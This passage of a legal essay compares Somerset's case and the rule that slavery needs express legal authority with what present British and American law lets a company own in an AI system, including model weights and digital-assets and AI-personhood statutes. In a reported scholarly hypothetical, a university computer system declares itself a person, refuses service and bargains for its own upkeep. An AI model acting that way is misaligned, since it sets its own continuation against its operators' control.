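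The broad rule, that slaves become free on arrival and stay free if they return to a colony, has the least support. Lord Northington stated the first half in Shanley v Harvey, though the case did not require it. The Paris courts supported both halves, but in cases more than a century apart, and the Amsterdam aldermen supported both in Snak's case. Van Polanen reads Knight's case as a decision that all slaves became free when they entered Scotland. But the Scottish judges said that the master's power could not be supported "in this country", and they did not say what would have happened if Knight had gone back to Jamaica.

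The rules also differ in what a court needs to apply them. In France and Amsterdam, the broad rule depended on a custom that made people free. A court without such a custom can still apply the express-authority rule, because it need only find that no law supports the owner's claim.

### Whether positive law includes custom

The judges who relied on the term "positive law" did not limit it to statutes. If they had, Senator Mason's admission that no state had established slavery by positive law would have left American slaveholders without a legal basis for slavery. Van Cleve reads Mansfield as meaning a statute or its equivalent, immemorial usage. Shaw's definition was broader and included any rule that drew its force from acquiescence.

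Shaw's definition of positive law is too loose for the express-authority rule, because almost any established system of slavery would meet it. If acquiescence is enough, people who hold slaves for a few decades without interference create the law that entitles them to do so. Virginians were in roughly that position before 1670, when the Assembly first defined who was a slave for life.

Mansfield's version excludes more because it requires the custom to be older than memory. English lawyers conventionally dated legal memory from 1189. Courts often presumed great age from long use, but they could not do so for a practice known to be recent.

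If a custom had to be immemorial to support slavery, no colony founded in the seventeenth century could have met the requirement, and slavery there would have been unlawful until an assembly enacted it. Most judges did not want this result, though Spooner would have welcomed it. Stowell avoided it by accepting the colonies' long custom as sufficient, which in practice meant a century and a half.

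The age of a law or custom is also a crude test, since an old custom can be vaguer than a new statute. Van Cleve suggests that Mansfield may have had a more exact test in mind, under which law or usage had to clearly authorise each kind of treatment that only a chattel slave could suffer. A custom of keeping unpaid servants would then not authorise a master to ship one abroad. The test also applies to statutes. The Dutch statute of 1776 meets it for the powers it lists, but the British customs exemption of 1698 does not.

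Custom can count as positive law without defeating the rule that slavery needs express legal authority, as long as the owner must show that the custom is settled and covers the power he wants to use. Counting custom as law doesn't always help owners, because in Toulouse and Amsterdam custom favored freedom and owners needed a statute to override it.

### If all property rests on human law

The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that ownership is not a natural relation between a person and a thing, and that property comes from conventions people keep because everyone benefits from stable possession. The English legal reformer Jeremy Bentham put a similar view more bluntly: "Property and law are born together, and die together." If they were right, a trunk belongs to its owner only because of human law, just as a slave did. Slavery would then need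 positive law, but so would the ownership of anything else, and Mansfield's principle would be trivial.

There is a good objection to the principle as a theory of where slavery comes from. A planter could accept Hume's view that property rests on human convention and ask why a court that protects his trunk should not also protect his claim to his slave. Shaw's answer was that all nations recognise property in trunks but not all recognise it in people. That explains why courts abroad would recognise one right and not the other, but it depends on what nations happen to agree about, and in 1700 a great many of them recognised property in people.

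The express-authority rule survives the objection because the rule concerns proof. Suppose a merchant in 1772 bought a newly invented machine and a rival took it. No act of Parliament specifically authorized ownership of such a machine, but a court would readily have allowed trover because the general law of goods already covered objects not yet invented. The merchant would have had to prove only that this machine was his.

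Someone who claimed a person as property had to prove more than someone who claimed goods. He had to show that the law of the place let anyone own a person, and then that he owned this one. Nobody disputed Steuart's purchase of Somerset, but Steuart could not show that English law allowed slavery. Mansfield would not let Dunning, Steuart's lawyer, establish this by analogy, as courts do when they extend the law of goods to a new machine.

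The difference rests on the word "odious". Medieval church lawyers had a maxim that odious things should be read narrowly and favourable things broadly, which Pope Boniface VIII included in a collection of 1298. Mansfield used the word in much the same way. Van Cleve and James Oldham prefer different reports of the judgment, but they agree that he wanted any custom supporting slavery read strictly. Under that approach, a claim to hold someone as a slave fails when the law is silent or unclear.

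Strict reading does not by itself favour freedom. The Dutch High Court and Mansfield used similar techniques of interpretation but differed in which law they treated as the exception. According to van Polanen, the Dutch court generally read local customs narrowly and Roman law broadly, which helped the owner in Claas's case. Mansfield was strict about the law that supported the master.

A follower of Bentham can also ask why freedom should be the starting point. Bentham rejected natural rights, and if property depends on law, so does liberty. Wallace could have said that where no law applied, neither Steuart nor Somerset had a right to rely on.

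Habeas corpus already required whoever held a prisoner to justify it, and it made no exception for people bought in Virginia. Mansfield was therefore applying an existing rule of positive law and did not need a theory of natural rights. Amsterdam had a similar rule. But this defence of the rule that slavery needs express legal authority works only where the law already requires a reason for holding people.

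### Whether calling slavery odious is a moral judgment

Mansfield said that no moral or political reasoning could introduce slavery, but he also called slavery odious, which sounds like moral reasoning. A slaveholder might fairly have complained that Mansfield used morality against him after forbidding him to use it in his favour.

Refusing a power is different from creating one. A judge who introduces slavery gives one person authority over another that no law has given him, while a judge who refuses leaves both with the rights they already had. Judges similarly resolve doubts about a penal statute in favour of the accused, and they can do this without thinking it wrong to punish thieves. "Odious" could likewise mean only that the power is too severe for anyone to have by inference.

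Mansfield's 1767 speech about the Dissenters supports this answer, because in it he did not keep morality out of the law. He said that natural and revealed religion were both part of the common law, looked there for a reason to punish people for their form of worship, and found none. He concluded only then that persecution had to rest on positive law. If he reasoned the same way about Somerset, he had considered the moral arguments and found that they did not support the master.

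Lofft's version of the Somerset judgment makes a moral claim, which Thomas Cobb's argument from natural law would contradict. The newspaper version only limits what judges may do, so even a judge who found Cobb convincing would have to wait for a statute before upholding slavery.

The slaveholder's power was "odious" not only because it was severe but because he held it over a person. The owner of a horse had just as much power over the animal. He could sell it, work it to exhaustion and have it killed, and no court required a statute authorising each of these acts. A judge therefore has to recognise someone as a person before the rule requiring positive law applies.

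In Gelly v Cleve, earlier English judges had treated a boy's religion as reason enough to let someone own him. In Calvin's Case, in 1608, the judges had allowed a Scot to hold property in England because he was born in allegiance to the King of England. Van Cleve notes that enslaved Africans, as non-Christian foreigners, could not have benefited from that reasoning. In his view, Mansfield dropped birth as the test, so that only a statute or an express, longstanding custom could remove a person's basic protections. Mansfield did not say this explicitly, but it follows fairly naturally from his ruling for Somerset, who was born in Africa.

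### What a legislature can do

The main weakness of the express-authority rule is that a legislature can satisfy it with one clear act. The Dutch States General passed such an act in 1776, and the Virginia Assembly had done so a century earlier. Congress passed one for the owners of runaways, so the rule did not help Thomas Sims. Courts in a few places had stronger grounds for rejecting slavery. The Scottish judges called the master's power unjust, and the Massachusetts constitution bound the state's own legislature.

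The strength of the rule that slavery needs positive law is that it makes owners seek legislation. In May 1772 they needed a new law for England, and the Commons avoided even discussing one. Van Cleve thinks a debate would have forced Parliament to decide, without the colonists' consent, whether England and the colonies should have different laws of slavery. In 1776 members also refused to act on motions against the slave trade, so the side that needed legislation lost both times. Parliament's inaction protected people like Somerset in England, but in Jamaica, where statutes already supported slavery, it protected the planters for another sixty years.

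How much protection the positive-law requirement gives depends on who makes the law. The French Crown could make law without a vote, as long as it persuaded the parlements to register it. The States General gave the Suriname planters most of what they wanted within five years of the first petition. Virginia's Assembly was elected, but planters sat in it and the people whose status it fixed could not vote.

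Owners who got a statute had to accept its terms, such as the French ban on sales and the Dutch time limit. A legislature could also repeal what it had granted, as Parliament did for most of the colonies in 1833. Parliament paid the owners £20 million, so the doubts about compensation that Van Cleve traces to Mansfield's judgment seem to have cost them less than they had feared.

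## What present law lets anyone own in an AI system

Charles Steuart claimed to own James Somerset himself, wherever Somerset was. A company that says it owns an AI system instead holds several separate rights, which come from different laws and last for different periods. Neither Parliament nor Congress has granted title to an AI system as a whole.

A hypothetical case shows the differences. A company trains a language model on rented servers. One of its engineers resigns and takes a copy of the weights (the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves) on his own memory stick. He then runs the model on his own computer.

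### The machines

A computer is owned in the same way as any other physical object. Low, Wan and Wu, in *The Future of Machines*, take it as given that the law now treats machines as property. In England an owner can sue anyone who takes his computer in conversion, the modern successor to trover. But in OBG v Allan (2007) the House of Lords confined conversion to tangible things, so copying the files without taking the computer is not conversion. American law varies by state. New York's highest court allowed a claim for conversion of electronic records in Thyroff v Nationwide (2007).

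Title to a machine lets its owner switch it off, which stops any copy of a model running on it, but gives him no power over a copy running elsewhere. Many AI companies lack even this power because they rent their machines. Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, trained its models on Amazon's cloud servers, so Amazon owned the machines and Stability had only a contract to use them. The company in the example owns neither the servers it trained on nor the computer on which its former engineer is now running the model.

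Criminal laws against unauthorised access, such as Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, protect a running system from intruders, but they do not settle who owns what is inside it.

### The code

Britain and the United States both protect computer programs by copyright, as literary works. Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 makes copyright "a property right" and makes an employer the first owner of copyright in what staff write in the course of their jobs, unless they agree otherwise. American law reaches a similar result by treating code that employees write as part of their jobs as a work made for hire.

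The copyright holder can stop others from copying, adapting or distributing the code, but not from writing different code that does the same job, because copyright does not cover ideas or methods.

Copyright in a program applies on any machine that runs it, because a computer must load a program into memory to run it, and courts treat the loading as copying. A federal appeals court held this in MAI v Peak (1993). In England, Mr Justice Laddie held in Sony v Ball (2004) that a memory chip that held Sony's data for a fraction of a second was an infringing copy for that time. If an engineer took his employer's code, the company could sue him for running it, even on his own computer. A court could order him to destroy the copies, but he would still own the computer.

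### The weights and Getty Images v Stability AI

The code that runs a model is often short, and a competent programmer can write a replacement, but the weights are much harder to replace. A training program, rather than a person, sets them by repeatedly comparing the model's predictions with the training data and changing the weights slightly to reduce the error.

Copyright normally needs a human author, which is awkward for the company. In Thaler v Perlmutter, a computer scientist tried to register a picture that he said his machine had made on its own. The Copyright Office refused and the courts upheld the refusal. *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. Thaler's picture had no human author by his own account, whereas a company can say that its engineers chose the data, the design and the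 training settings. It could add that a photographer is the author of a photograph even though the camera records the scene. This comparison is not very close, because a photographer can see what she is framing, while engineers cannot foresee what any given weight will be. The company also cannot rely on the cost of training, since the Supreme Court held in Feist v Rural (1991) that labour alone does not earn copyright.

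English law offers more hope to a would-be owner. For a computer-generated work, the 1988 act names as author the person who made the arrangements needed to create it. Legal Futures' *Let robots own property, Supreme Court justice suggests* reports a lecture in which Lord Hodge, a Supreme Court justice, warned that this rule could produce many disputes. The work must also be original, which requires the author's own intellectual creation, a test that Legal 500's *The Gruffalo Goes To Court* (2026) describes as recently confirmed. It is hard to see how a work without a human author passes. Britain also gives a separate right to people who invest in databases, but the European Court of Justice held in 2004 that investment in creating the data, as opposed to collecting it, does not count, and a model's weights are created.

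No English or American court is known to have ruled on whether weights have copyright of their own. The closest English case is about whether they infringe someone else's. Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability for using its photographs, and abandoned its claim about the training once it accepted that this had taken place outside the United Kingdom. It pressed on with the argument that Stability was bringing an "infringing copy" into the country whenever somebody there downloaded the weights. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this in November 2025, in a judgment published by The National Archives. Her reasoning on the point went as follows:

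1. An infringing copy must be an "article", but an article need not be a physical object. An electronic copy in cloud storage can be one.
2. An infringing copy must at some time have contained a copy of the work. Getty did not claim that the weights held its pictures, and they could hardly have held all the training images. One dataset used in the training came to about 220 terabytes, and the weights for the early versions fit in 3.44 gigabytes.
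3. What someone "makes", when making an intangible article, is the record. Working out the information in the record does not count.
4. If she was wrong about the second step, a download in Britain would count as importing the model. Using it through a website would not, because the user never receives a copy.

(She described cloud storage as having no physical form. It is really on disks in somebody's building, so the contrast with a memory chip is less sharp than it sounds.)

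The judgment does not address what Stability owns, but it bears on the question because Smith attached copyright consequences to particular records and not to the model as a pattern of numbers that might exist in many places. While explaining why the weights contain no photographs, she also described them as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt". A defendant could quote that phrase against any company that claimed its engineers had authored its model's weights.

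Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on 16 December 2025, explaining in the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025) that reasonable lawyers could differ on the point, that no court had considered it before, and that it might affect software generally. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, as Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in the week of the hearing, and Legal 500 still referred to the appeal as current on 23 November 2026. If Getty wins, Stability may need other people's permission to distribute its model in Britain, but the ruling would not decide whether Stability has a copyright in the weights.

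American litigation has also concentrated on the training material. In 2026 a federal appeals court held that ROSS Intelligence had no fair-use defence for training a legal search tool on a competitor's summaries of cases. According to Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026), the court expressly distinguished generative AI. The case concerned ROSS's copying, and nobody asked the court to decide who owned the resulting tool.

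### Secrecy and contracts

A company that keeps its weights to itself can rely on trade secrecy. In both countries the information must be secret and commercially valuable because it is secret, and the holder must have taken reasonable steps to protect it. The holder can then stop people from improperly acquiring, using or disclosing it. This covers the engineer's running copy and his memory stick, and anyone he passes the weights to who knows, or ought to know, how he got them. It does not cover a rival who trains a similar model independently, and the protection ends once the information is public. Stability put the weights of several versions of Stable Diffusion online for anyone to download, so it can't claim that those are secret.

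US and English law describe the right in a trade secret differently. In Ruckelshaus v Monsanto (1984) the US Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property which the government may not take without compensation. English judges usually explain the protection as a duty of confidence owed by the person who received the information.

Contracts fill many of the gaps. Staff promise confidentiality and assign their inventions. Customers agree not to copy the model or resell access to it. A developer who releases weights can attach licence terms, as Stability did for one of its models from December 2023. A contract can forbid almost anything, even running a copy, but it binds only the people who agreed to it.

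| What the company holds | What it can stop | Whether this covers a running copy |
|---|---|---|
| Title to a machine | Taking, using or damaging the machine | Only while the copy runs on that machine |
| Copyright in code | Copying, adapting or distributing the code | Yes, on any machine |
| Copyright in weights | The same for the weights, if the copyright exists | Yes, if it exists |
| Trade secret | Improper acquisition, use or disclosure | Yes, until the secret is out |
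| Contract | Whatever the terms forbid | Only against someone who agreed to them |

The company should therefore win against its engineer, who broke his contract and took a trade secret. But if he posts the weights online, a student who has never heard of the company could download them and run them with her own code. The company does not own her computer or the copyright in her code, it has no contract with her, and the weights are probably no longer a trade secret. It could stop her only if it held a copyright in the weights, which it may not.

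An owner of goods is in a much stronger position. If the engineer had stolen a server and sold it to the student, the company could generally recover it from her, even if she did not know it was stolen.

### Why courts refuse property in information

English courts have for decades been unreceptive to an argument the company might want to make, that the weights are simply its property, as a server is. In Oxford v Moss (1979), a student at Liverpool University got hold of the proof of an examination paper. Because he meant to read it and put it back, the prosecution charged him with stealing the confidential information on it rather than the paper itself. The court held that this information was not property within the Theft Act, so he had not committed theft.

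In Your Response v Datateam (2014), a company that managed a magazine publisher's subscriber database refused to hand it over until the publisher paid its bills. A garage can keep a car until the owner pays for repairs, but the Court of Appeal held that nobody can keep a database in this way, because the right depends on possession and only tangible things can be possessed. Lord Justice Floyd added that the law had been reluctant to treat information itself as property, though it might give rise to statutory rights such as copyright. In a 2021 patent case brought by Stephen Thaler, Lord Justice Arnold said that there is no property in information.

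The usual reason not to treat information as property, which Low and colleagues give, is that it is non-rivalrous, meaning one person's use leaves as much for everybody else. A student who copies a company's model weights, unlike one who takes its server, leaves the company with everything it had. A general right of property in information would also let its holder restrain people who had learned it honestly or worked it out for themselves. Low and colleagues think that people who talk of "owning" data mean controlling it, and that their argument is circular because it justifies ownership by control and control by ownership.

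In Millar v Taylor (1769), Lord Mansfield and two of his three colleagues held that authors had a perpetual copyright at common law, partly because it was just that a writer should profit from his own work. Three years later, in Somerset's case, he refused to accept that kind of moral reasoning as a basis for property in a person. The House of Lords rejected perpetual copyright in Donaldson v Becket (1774), and copyright has since depended on statute.

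English law now requires legislation before anyone can own information or hold a slave. Parliament must act in the case of information because judges see no good ground for excluding everyone else from using it. Slavery needs express authority because the power over a person is so severe. An AI company could meet the first requirement, for instance through a statute granting copyright in model weights, and still be far from meeting the second, because copyright is a right to stop copying, not a power over a person.

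### The UK Act of 2025

English lawyers traditionally sorted personal property into things in possession, which are physical objects, and things in action, which are rights enforced by suing, such as debts. A bitcoin fits neither category, a difficulty that Yang (2025) calls longstanding in *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*. The Law Commission's *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 has received Royal Assent* states that the commission wanted legislation to confirm that a further category existed, which could include crypto-tokens "and potentially other assets".

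The *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* became law on 2 December 2025 and applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Its one operative section provides that a thing, including a digital thing, is "not prevented" from being property "merely because" it fits neither of the two traditional categories.

The section removes only one objection, so a court must still decide whether a thing has the characteristics of property. Mishcon de Reya's *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* (2026) lists these as being definable, identifiable, transferable, open to exclusive control, reasonably permanent and rivalrous. Weights meet most of these criteria but are not rivalrous, because copying them leaves the originals on the company's disk, whereas spending a token removes it from the owner's wallet.

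A system that ran as a single copy, with memories nobody had duplicated and one party able to control it, would have a better chance of counting as property than a file of numbers does. That is uncomfortable, because such a system is also closer to what most people would imagine as an AI person.

An owner could argue that the act gives him the express authority that Steuart lacked, because it explicitly covers digital things and Parliament passed it knowing that judges would use it to recognise new property. The argument fails because the act of 2025 names no asset and confers no power, whereas the Dutch statute of 1776 named the people it covered and listed the master's powers over them. Parliament seems to have been careful about this. An earlier version, the UK Parliament's *Property (Digital Assets etc) Bill [HL]*, had a long title about things "capable of being" objects of property rights.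 In the final text, which Transblawg's *An Act* reproduces, the phrase is "not prevented from being".

The act leaves judges free to extend property to new things by reasoning from old ones, rather than expressly authorizing each extension. That is sensible for crypto-tokens, but Dunning proposed the same method in Somerset's case and Mansfield refused it. A judge who took the express-authority rule seriously would not read a general permission to develop property law as permission to allow slavery.

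She could also rely on the word "merely." If being a person is a reason something cannot be owned, it is a different reason from the one Parliament removed, so the act leaves it intact.

Ordinary principles of interpretation support the same conclusion. English courts generally read statutes as covering later inventions, and Smith did so when she brought cloud storage within an act of 1988. But in the Getty judgment she also quoted Lord Wilberforce's warning that courts should be much less willing to do this when the new subject is "different in kind or dimension" from what the statute was passed for, and that they cannot fill gaps by guessing what Parliament would have wanted. That warning would apply to an AI person, which would be different in kind from a bitcoin.

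### American laws that deny AI personhood

Several American states have passed laws denying AI systems legal personhood. Idaho provided in 2022 that artificial intelligence, environmental elements, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood. In 2023 North Dakota excluded a nearly identical list from its general statutory definition of a person. In 2024 Utah barred government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood in artificial intelligence, bodies of water, land, plants, animals, the weather and astronomical objects.

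These lists show that the main target was the movement to give legal rights to rivers and animals. They also leave open who, if anyone, owns the things they list. The Moon is not a person in Utah, and nobody there owns it. A wild deer is not a person in Idaho, and a hunter owns it only after lawfully killing or capturing it.

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in 2025, is more ambitious. It would declare AI systems to be "nonsentient entities for all purposes under the laws of this state" and bar anyone from giving them "the status of person or any form of legal personhood". An AI system also could not marry, hold a leadership position in a business, own property or bear liability (Strohacker 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*).

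In April 2026, the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* listed the bill as still in the House Technology and Innovation Committee, which, according to Fox News, Claggett chairs. The bill will lapse if both chambers have not passed it by the end of 2026, when the assembly's term ends.

Unlike the three enacted laws, the bill uses the word "owner", which it defines as anyone who "creates, controls, deploys, operates, or otherwise exercises authority over an AI system". Under that definition, the engineer who ran off with the weights, the student and the company are all owners, with no order of priority among them. This would be a very poor rule for deciding title, but it makes sense as a rule about blame, since the bill requires owners to supervise their systems and makes them answer for harm. Claggett told News From The States that courts should hold responsible the human who transgressed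 and "not some machine that somebody hid behind".

Steuart would easily have met a definition like this, since he exercised authority over Somerset. The court asked what law entitled him to do so.

One clause comes closer to granting property. It would attribute all "assets and proprietary interests" that an AI system generates or manages, or that are "otherwise associated with" it, to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. Most of the clause concerns what a system produces, much as the French edict of 1716 let a master keep whatever his slave earned. The words "otherwise associated with" might cover rights in the system itself, such as a copyright in its weights. But the clause only allocates interests that already exist, and the developer, the deployer and the operator may be different people. Federal law also largely bars states from creating their own versions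 of copyright, so Ohio could not easily give the company the right it lacks against the student.

Legal personhood does not rule out ownership either. Lord Hodge thought that legislation could make a machine a legal person, able to hold intellectual property "and in turn to be owned by a financial institution". Companies already work somewhat like this, since a company owns its assets and its shareholders own its shares. Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, writes that a company's legal personality usually involves the capacity to sue and be sued, make contracts, take on debt, own property and commit crimes. A state that withholds these capacities from an AI system prevents it from bringing a lawsuit in its own name. That would matter a great deal to an AI person, since even Claas, whom Dutch law treated as unable to sue, had a lawyer appointed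 by the court in Amsterdam. Withholding the capacities adds nothing to the company's list of rights, and the student could keep running her copy in Boise or Salt Lake City as lawfully as before.

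## Whether owning an AI person would need new legislation

No statute in Britain or the United States gives anyone title to an AI system as a whole. If such a system were a person, Somerset's case would seem to leave it without an owner until a legislature passed a new law. The argument runs as follows:

1. Courts enforce ownership of a person only where a law plainly grants it.
2. An AI person is a person in the sense that this rule requires.
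3. No present law plainly grants ownership of an AI person.
4. So no court should enforce anyone's ownership of an AI person until a legislature grants it.

The conclusion applies only to a claim to own the person, as Charles Steuart claimed to own James Somerset. A company would still own its computers and any copyright in its code, and the AI person would not gain positive rights, such as a right to keep running on somebody's machine.

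### Calverley, Solum and Hubbard

Calverley (2007), a lawyer, asked whether people could create a machine and make it a slave, and at what point a machine treated as property would begin to have a moral claim. He started from Somerset's case, whose outcome he attributed to English law not providing for slavery. He called the reasoning in Dred Scott's case "identical", because each result depended on positive law and would probably have been different under a different law.

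Calverley is right that Mansfield and Taney both looked for positive law, but Mansfield wanted the master to show a law that gave him his power, while Taney wanted Scott to show that the framers of the Constitution had meant to include people like him. (Calverley also says Taney ruled that Scott was not a person under the Constitution, but the ruling was that Black Americans were not citizens.) An AI person would do much better under Mansfield's approach, because the owner would have to show a law that allowed the ownership.

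Calverley doubted that positive law alone could settle the matter, since judges might have to bring moral considerations into their decisions. He thought that a machine with both autonomy and intentionality, meaning thoughts that are about something, could probably avoid being viewed "purely as property". He may be right, but this view doesn't come from Somerset's case, where nobody asked whether Somerset was autonomous.

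An earlier article, *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (Solum 1992), imagined a lawyer suing an AI's owner on the AI's behalf. The AI claimed that nobody could own it under the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery in the United States. One defence Solum considered was that people own AI systems because they make them. The philosopher John Locke had argued that each person owns his labour and what he makes with it. If Locke was right, engineers who make an AI person seem to own a person.

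If making something meant owning it, parents would own their children. Locke avoided this conclusion by saying that God, rather than their fathers, makes children. Solum thought the theology was unnecessary. If scientists built an exact duplicate of a human being from raw chemicals, he wrote, that human would not be a slave, so being an artefact cannot be what makes someone property. He concluded that the maker's argument adds nothing, and that deciding whether an AI should be treated as a person already decides whether it is property.

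Solum's reply to Locke is convincing, but his conclusion moves too quickly from morality to law. American slave states prosecuted enslaved people for crimes, as persons, while letting owners sell them as goods. A court that found an AI to be a person would therefore need a further rule to conclude that nobody owns it, and the express-authority rule is one candidate. Solum partly allows for this, noting that even an owned AI could have some constitutional rights.

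He also considered the argument that nobody would pay to create AI systems if they could not own them. He answered that most people would reject human slavery even if it made the slaves better off overall, and that we might owe it to AI persons not to create them as slaves. Paulina Heijer's lawyer made an economic argument too, telling the Amsterdam aldermen in 1735 that the colonies would suffer if they freed Claas. Such arguments are about what the law should be, and Mansfield told the merchants who relied on them to take them to Parliament.

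In 2011 Hubbard, in *Do Androids Dream?*, imagined that every screen at a university showed the same message. The university's computer system announced that it was now a person, refused to be a slave, and offered 70% of its computing capacity in exchange for power and upkeep. Hubbard, a law professor, argued that an artefact like this should have a legal right to own itself if it had three capacities:

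- It can interact with its surroundings and engage in complex thought and communication.
- It has a sense of being a self and cares about carrying out its own plan for its life.
- It can live in a community with other persons, at least on the basis of mutual self-interest.

Hubbard allowed an exception where there was "a very good reason" to withhold the right. This is looser than Mansfield's rule that slavery needs express authority, because a judge could accept an argument that such a reason exists, like the one John Dunning tried to make for Steuart, whereas only a law can grant express authority. But Hubbard provides a test for who counts as a person, which Mansfield's judgment lacks.

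### Somerset was already a person in court

Mansfield did not need a test of personhood, because everyone in the King's Bench knew that Somerset was a human being. The court had issued a writ of habeas corpus for him as it would have for any prisoner. Mansfield ruled on what a master must show to hold a person, and he took for granted that Somerset was one. A company could accept that ruling and reply that it does not apply to its software, because its software is not a person.

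The history before 1772 weakens this reply. The judges in Butts v Penny and Gelly v Cleve allowed trover for people they knew to be human, so being human did not by itself keep someone from being treated as goods. Mansfield ignored their religious exclusion without a statute requiring it, so judges have changed their minds before about whom the law protects.

Still, applying Mansfield's rule to an AI person would be a larger step than the one he took, because it would extend legal protection to a new kind of being. Mansfield was refusing to make an exception to existing protection. Chief Justice Holt's court had already held in Smith v Gould that Black people were no different from others at common law, and habeas corpus had long covered human captives of every kind.

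Proving that an AI was a person would also be difficult. Solum predicted that the AI would have to persuade the court, and that judges and juries would be sceptical because in their experience only creatures with brains had ever understood anything. He pictured its lawyer calling an expert on the Turing test, in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a human by their written answers. The owner's lawyer would call the philosopher John Searle, who argued that a computer could give all the right answers by manipulating symbols without understanding them. Thomas Lewis had a much easier task in 1771, because Mansfield told the jury to presume him free unless Stapylton proved otherwise. A court would almost certainly presume that a program was property, so a real AI person might lose because it could not prove that it was a person.

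### Happy the elephant

American courts have recently considered whether habeas corpus can protect a being that is not human. The Nonhuman Rights Project, a charity, has petitioned several of them on behalf of chimpanzees and elephants, including Happy, an Asian elephant who had lived at the Bronx Zoo for 45 years. The charity argued that Happy was so autonomous and intelligent that she had a right to liberty, and it asked the court to move her to a sanctuary. It did not claim that the zoo had broken any law on the care of elephants.

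In *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Breheny* (2022), New York's highest court refused, by five votes to two, to grant habeas corpus to an elephant named Happy. Chief Judge DiFiore accepted that elephants are intelligent but held that this was irrelevant. In her view, habeas corpus protects humans "because they are humans with certain fundamental liberty rights recognized by law". She called the dissenting judges' comparison with enslaved people "odious" and thought that a ruling for Happy would threaten farming, medical research and the keeping of pets.

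Judges Rowan Wilson and Jenny Rivera dissented from DiFiore's opinion, and both relied on Somerset's case. Wilson argued that it did not matter whether Happy was a person. He reasoned that English and American courts had issued writs of habeas corpus for enslaved people even though the law treated them as chattels, so being owned could not bar someone from the writ. He noted that DiFiore had praised the judge who freed the Lemmons' eight slaves as "courageous" and "heroic". He also noted that the same zoo broke no statute when it exhibited Ota Benga, a Mbuti man from the Congo, in its monkey house in 1906.

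Rivera's best point was that the majority's reasoning was circular. Saying that humans have the right because they are human, and elephants lack it because they are not, doesn't explain why being human matters. She pointed to Standing Bear, a Native American leader who won his release through habeas corpus in 1879 although the federal government argued that he was not a "person" under the law. The judge consulted Webster's dictionary, whose definitions of a person included "a self-conscious being". An AI person's lawyer could cite that definition, though nobody doubted that Standing Bear was human.

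The dissents show that property can be the subject of habeas corpus, which would matter a great deal to an AI person. Their case that the writ extends beyond humans is weaker, because every successful petitioner on their long list was human.

Mansfield freed Somerset because he found no English law that allowed the detention, and New York had a statute that freed the Lemmons' slaves. Wilson also misreads these cases, then, when he says courts used the writ against detentions that were otherwise legal but unjust. DiFiore is closer to them when she says a habeas court asks whether a confinement is legal.

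Wilson wanted judges to weigh the value of confining an animal, to the captor and to society, against the value of releasing it. This test would have been dangerous for Somerset. Mansfield estimated from the bench that freeing people like him would cost their masters more than £700,000, and a judge weighing interests would have had to consider that loss. Under the express-authority rule the loss was irrelevant, because no law supported Steuart's claim.

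### The Colorado elephants

In *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society* (2025), the charity sought habeas corpus for five African elephants at a zoo in Colorado Springs and lost again. Six justices of the Colorado Supreme Court agreed that the state's habeas statute covers only a "person", and that this means a human being. Colorado's general definition of "person" also includes corporations and any "other legal entity". An AI person might try to qualify as a legal entity, but it would have to show that some law already recognised it as one.

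The justices added that they would have reached the same result under the common law. They reasoned that treating animals as persons would be such a "monumental change in the law" that the legislature would have made it explicit. They also rejected the idea that the writ depends on passing a test of autonomy, so having Hubbard's three capacities would probably not be enough to obtain it.

Mansfield required plain law before anyone could own a person, while the Colorado rule requires plain law before a non-human can be a person. No plain law of either kind exists for an AI person, so a judge who starts with Mansfield's rule will find that nobody owns it, but will find that it is still a thing if they start with Colorado's. Neither rule settles which the judge should apply first.

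The courts' reasons do not all apply equally well to an AI person:

| Reason for refusing the elephants | Would it count against an AI person? |
|---|---|
| The writ protects humans because they are human | Yes |
| The legislature would have said so plainly if "person" covered non-humans | Yes |
| Animals cannot take on legal duties | Probably not, if the AI person can make promises and keep them |
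| Laws on zoos expressly allow them to keep elephants | No, unless a similar law authorises holding AI persons |
| The petition asks for a different confinement, not for release | Perhaps, because a program always needs a computer to run on |
| A ruling for the animal would disrupt whole industries | Yes, and the AI industry would say so |

Some of these reasons are weak. Wilson replied that infants cannot take on duties either, and that nobody denies them the writ. He answered the point about transfers with English cases where judges used habeas corpus to move a child from one guardian to another, including one that Mansfield decided in 1774. Chief Justice Shaw did much the same in Boston for Med, who was too young to look after herself.

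But the first two reasons were enough to decide both cases. DiFiore wrote that using habeas corpus to extend personhood "beyond living humans is not a matter for the courts", which covers an AI person as clearly as an elephant. Because the case did not involve an AI, a later judge in New York could treat the remark as unnecessary to the decision, as lawyers did with Lord Northington's statement about English ground in Shanley v Harvey, but a lower-court judge would probably follow it.

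Courts elsewhere have been bolder. Wilson cites an Argentine court that in 2016 granted habeas corpus to a chimpanzee named Cecilia and ordered her transfer to a sanctuary in Brazil. He also cites a 2017 ruling for a bear in Colombia, but the country's Constitutional Court rejected the claim in 2020.

### Ownership without a statute

People can own elephants without a statute that says so, because the common law has treated animals as property for as long as there are records of it. In Pierson v Post (1805), which DiFiore cites, New York judges relied on old legal writers and general principles to decide which of two hunters owned a fox. In 1881 the state's highest court abandoned the old rule that taking a dog could not be larceny, because the reasoning behind it no longer suited modern society. Judges have extended property in animals by the kind of reasoning that Mansfield would not use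 for slavery.

The AI company's best argument is that a computer system is like a dog or a new machine, in that general property law covers it without any special grant and nothing has happened to take it out of that law. The company may not own everything it would like to, since courts are reluctant to recognise property in information, but that problem concerns files and has nothing to do with whether the AI is a person.

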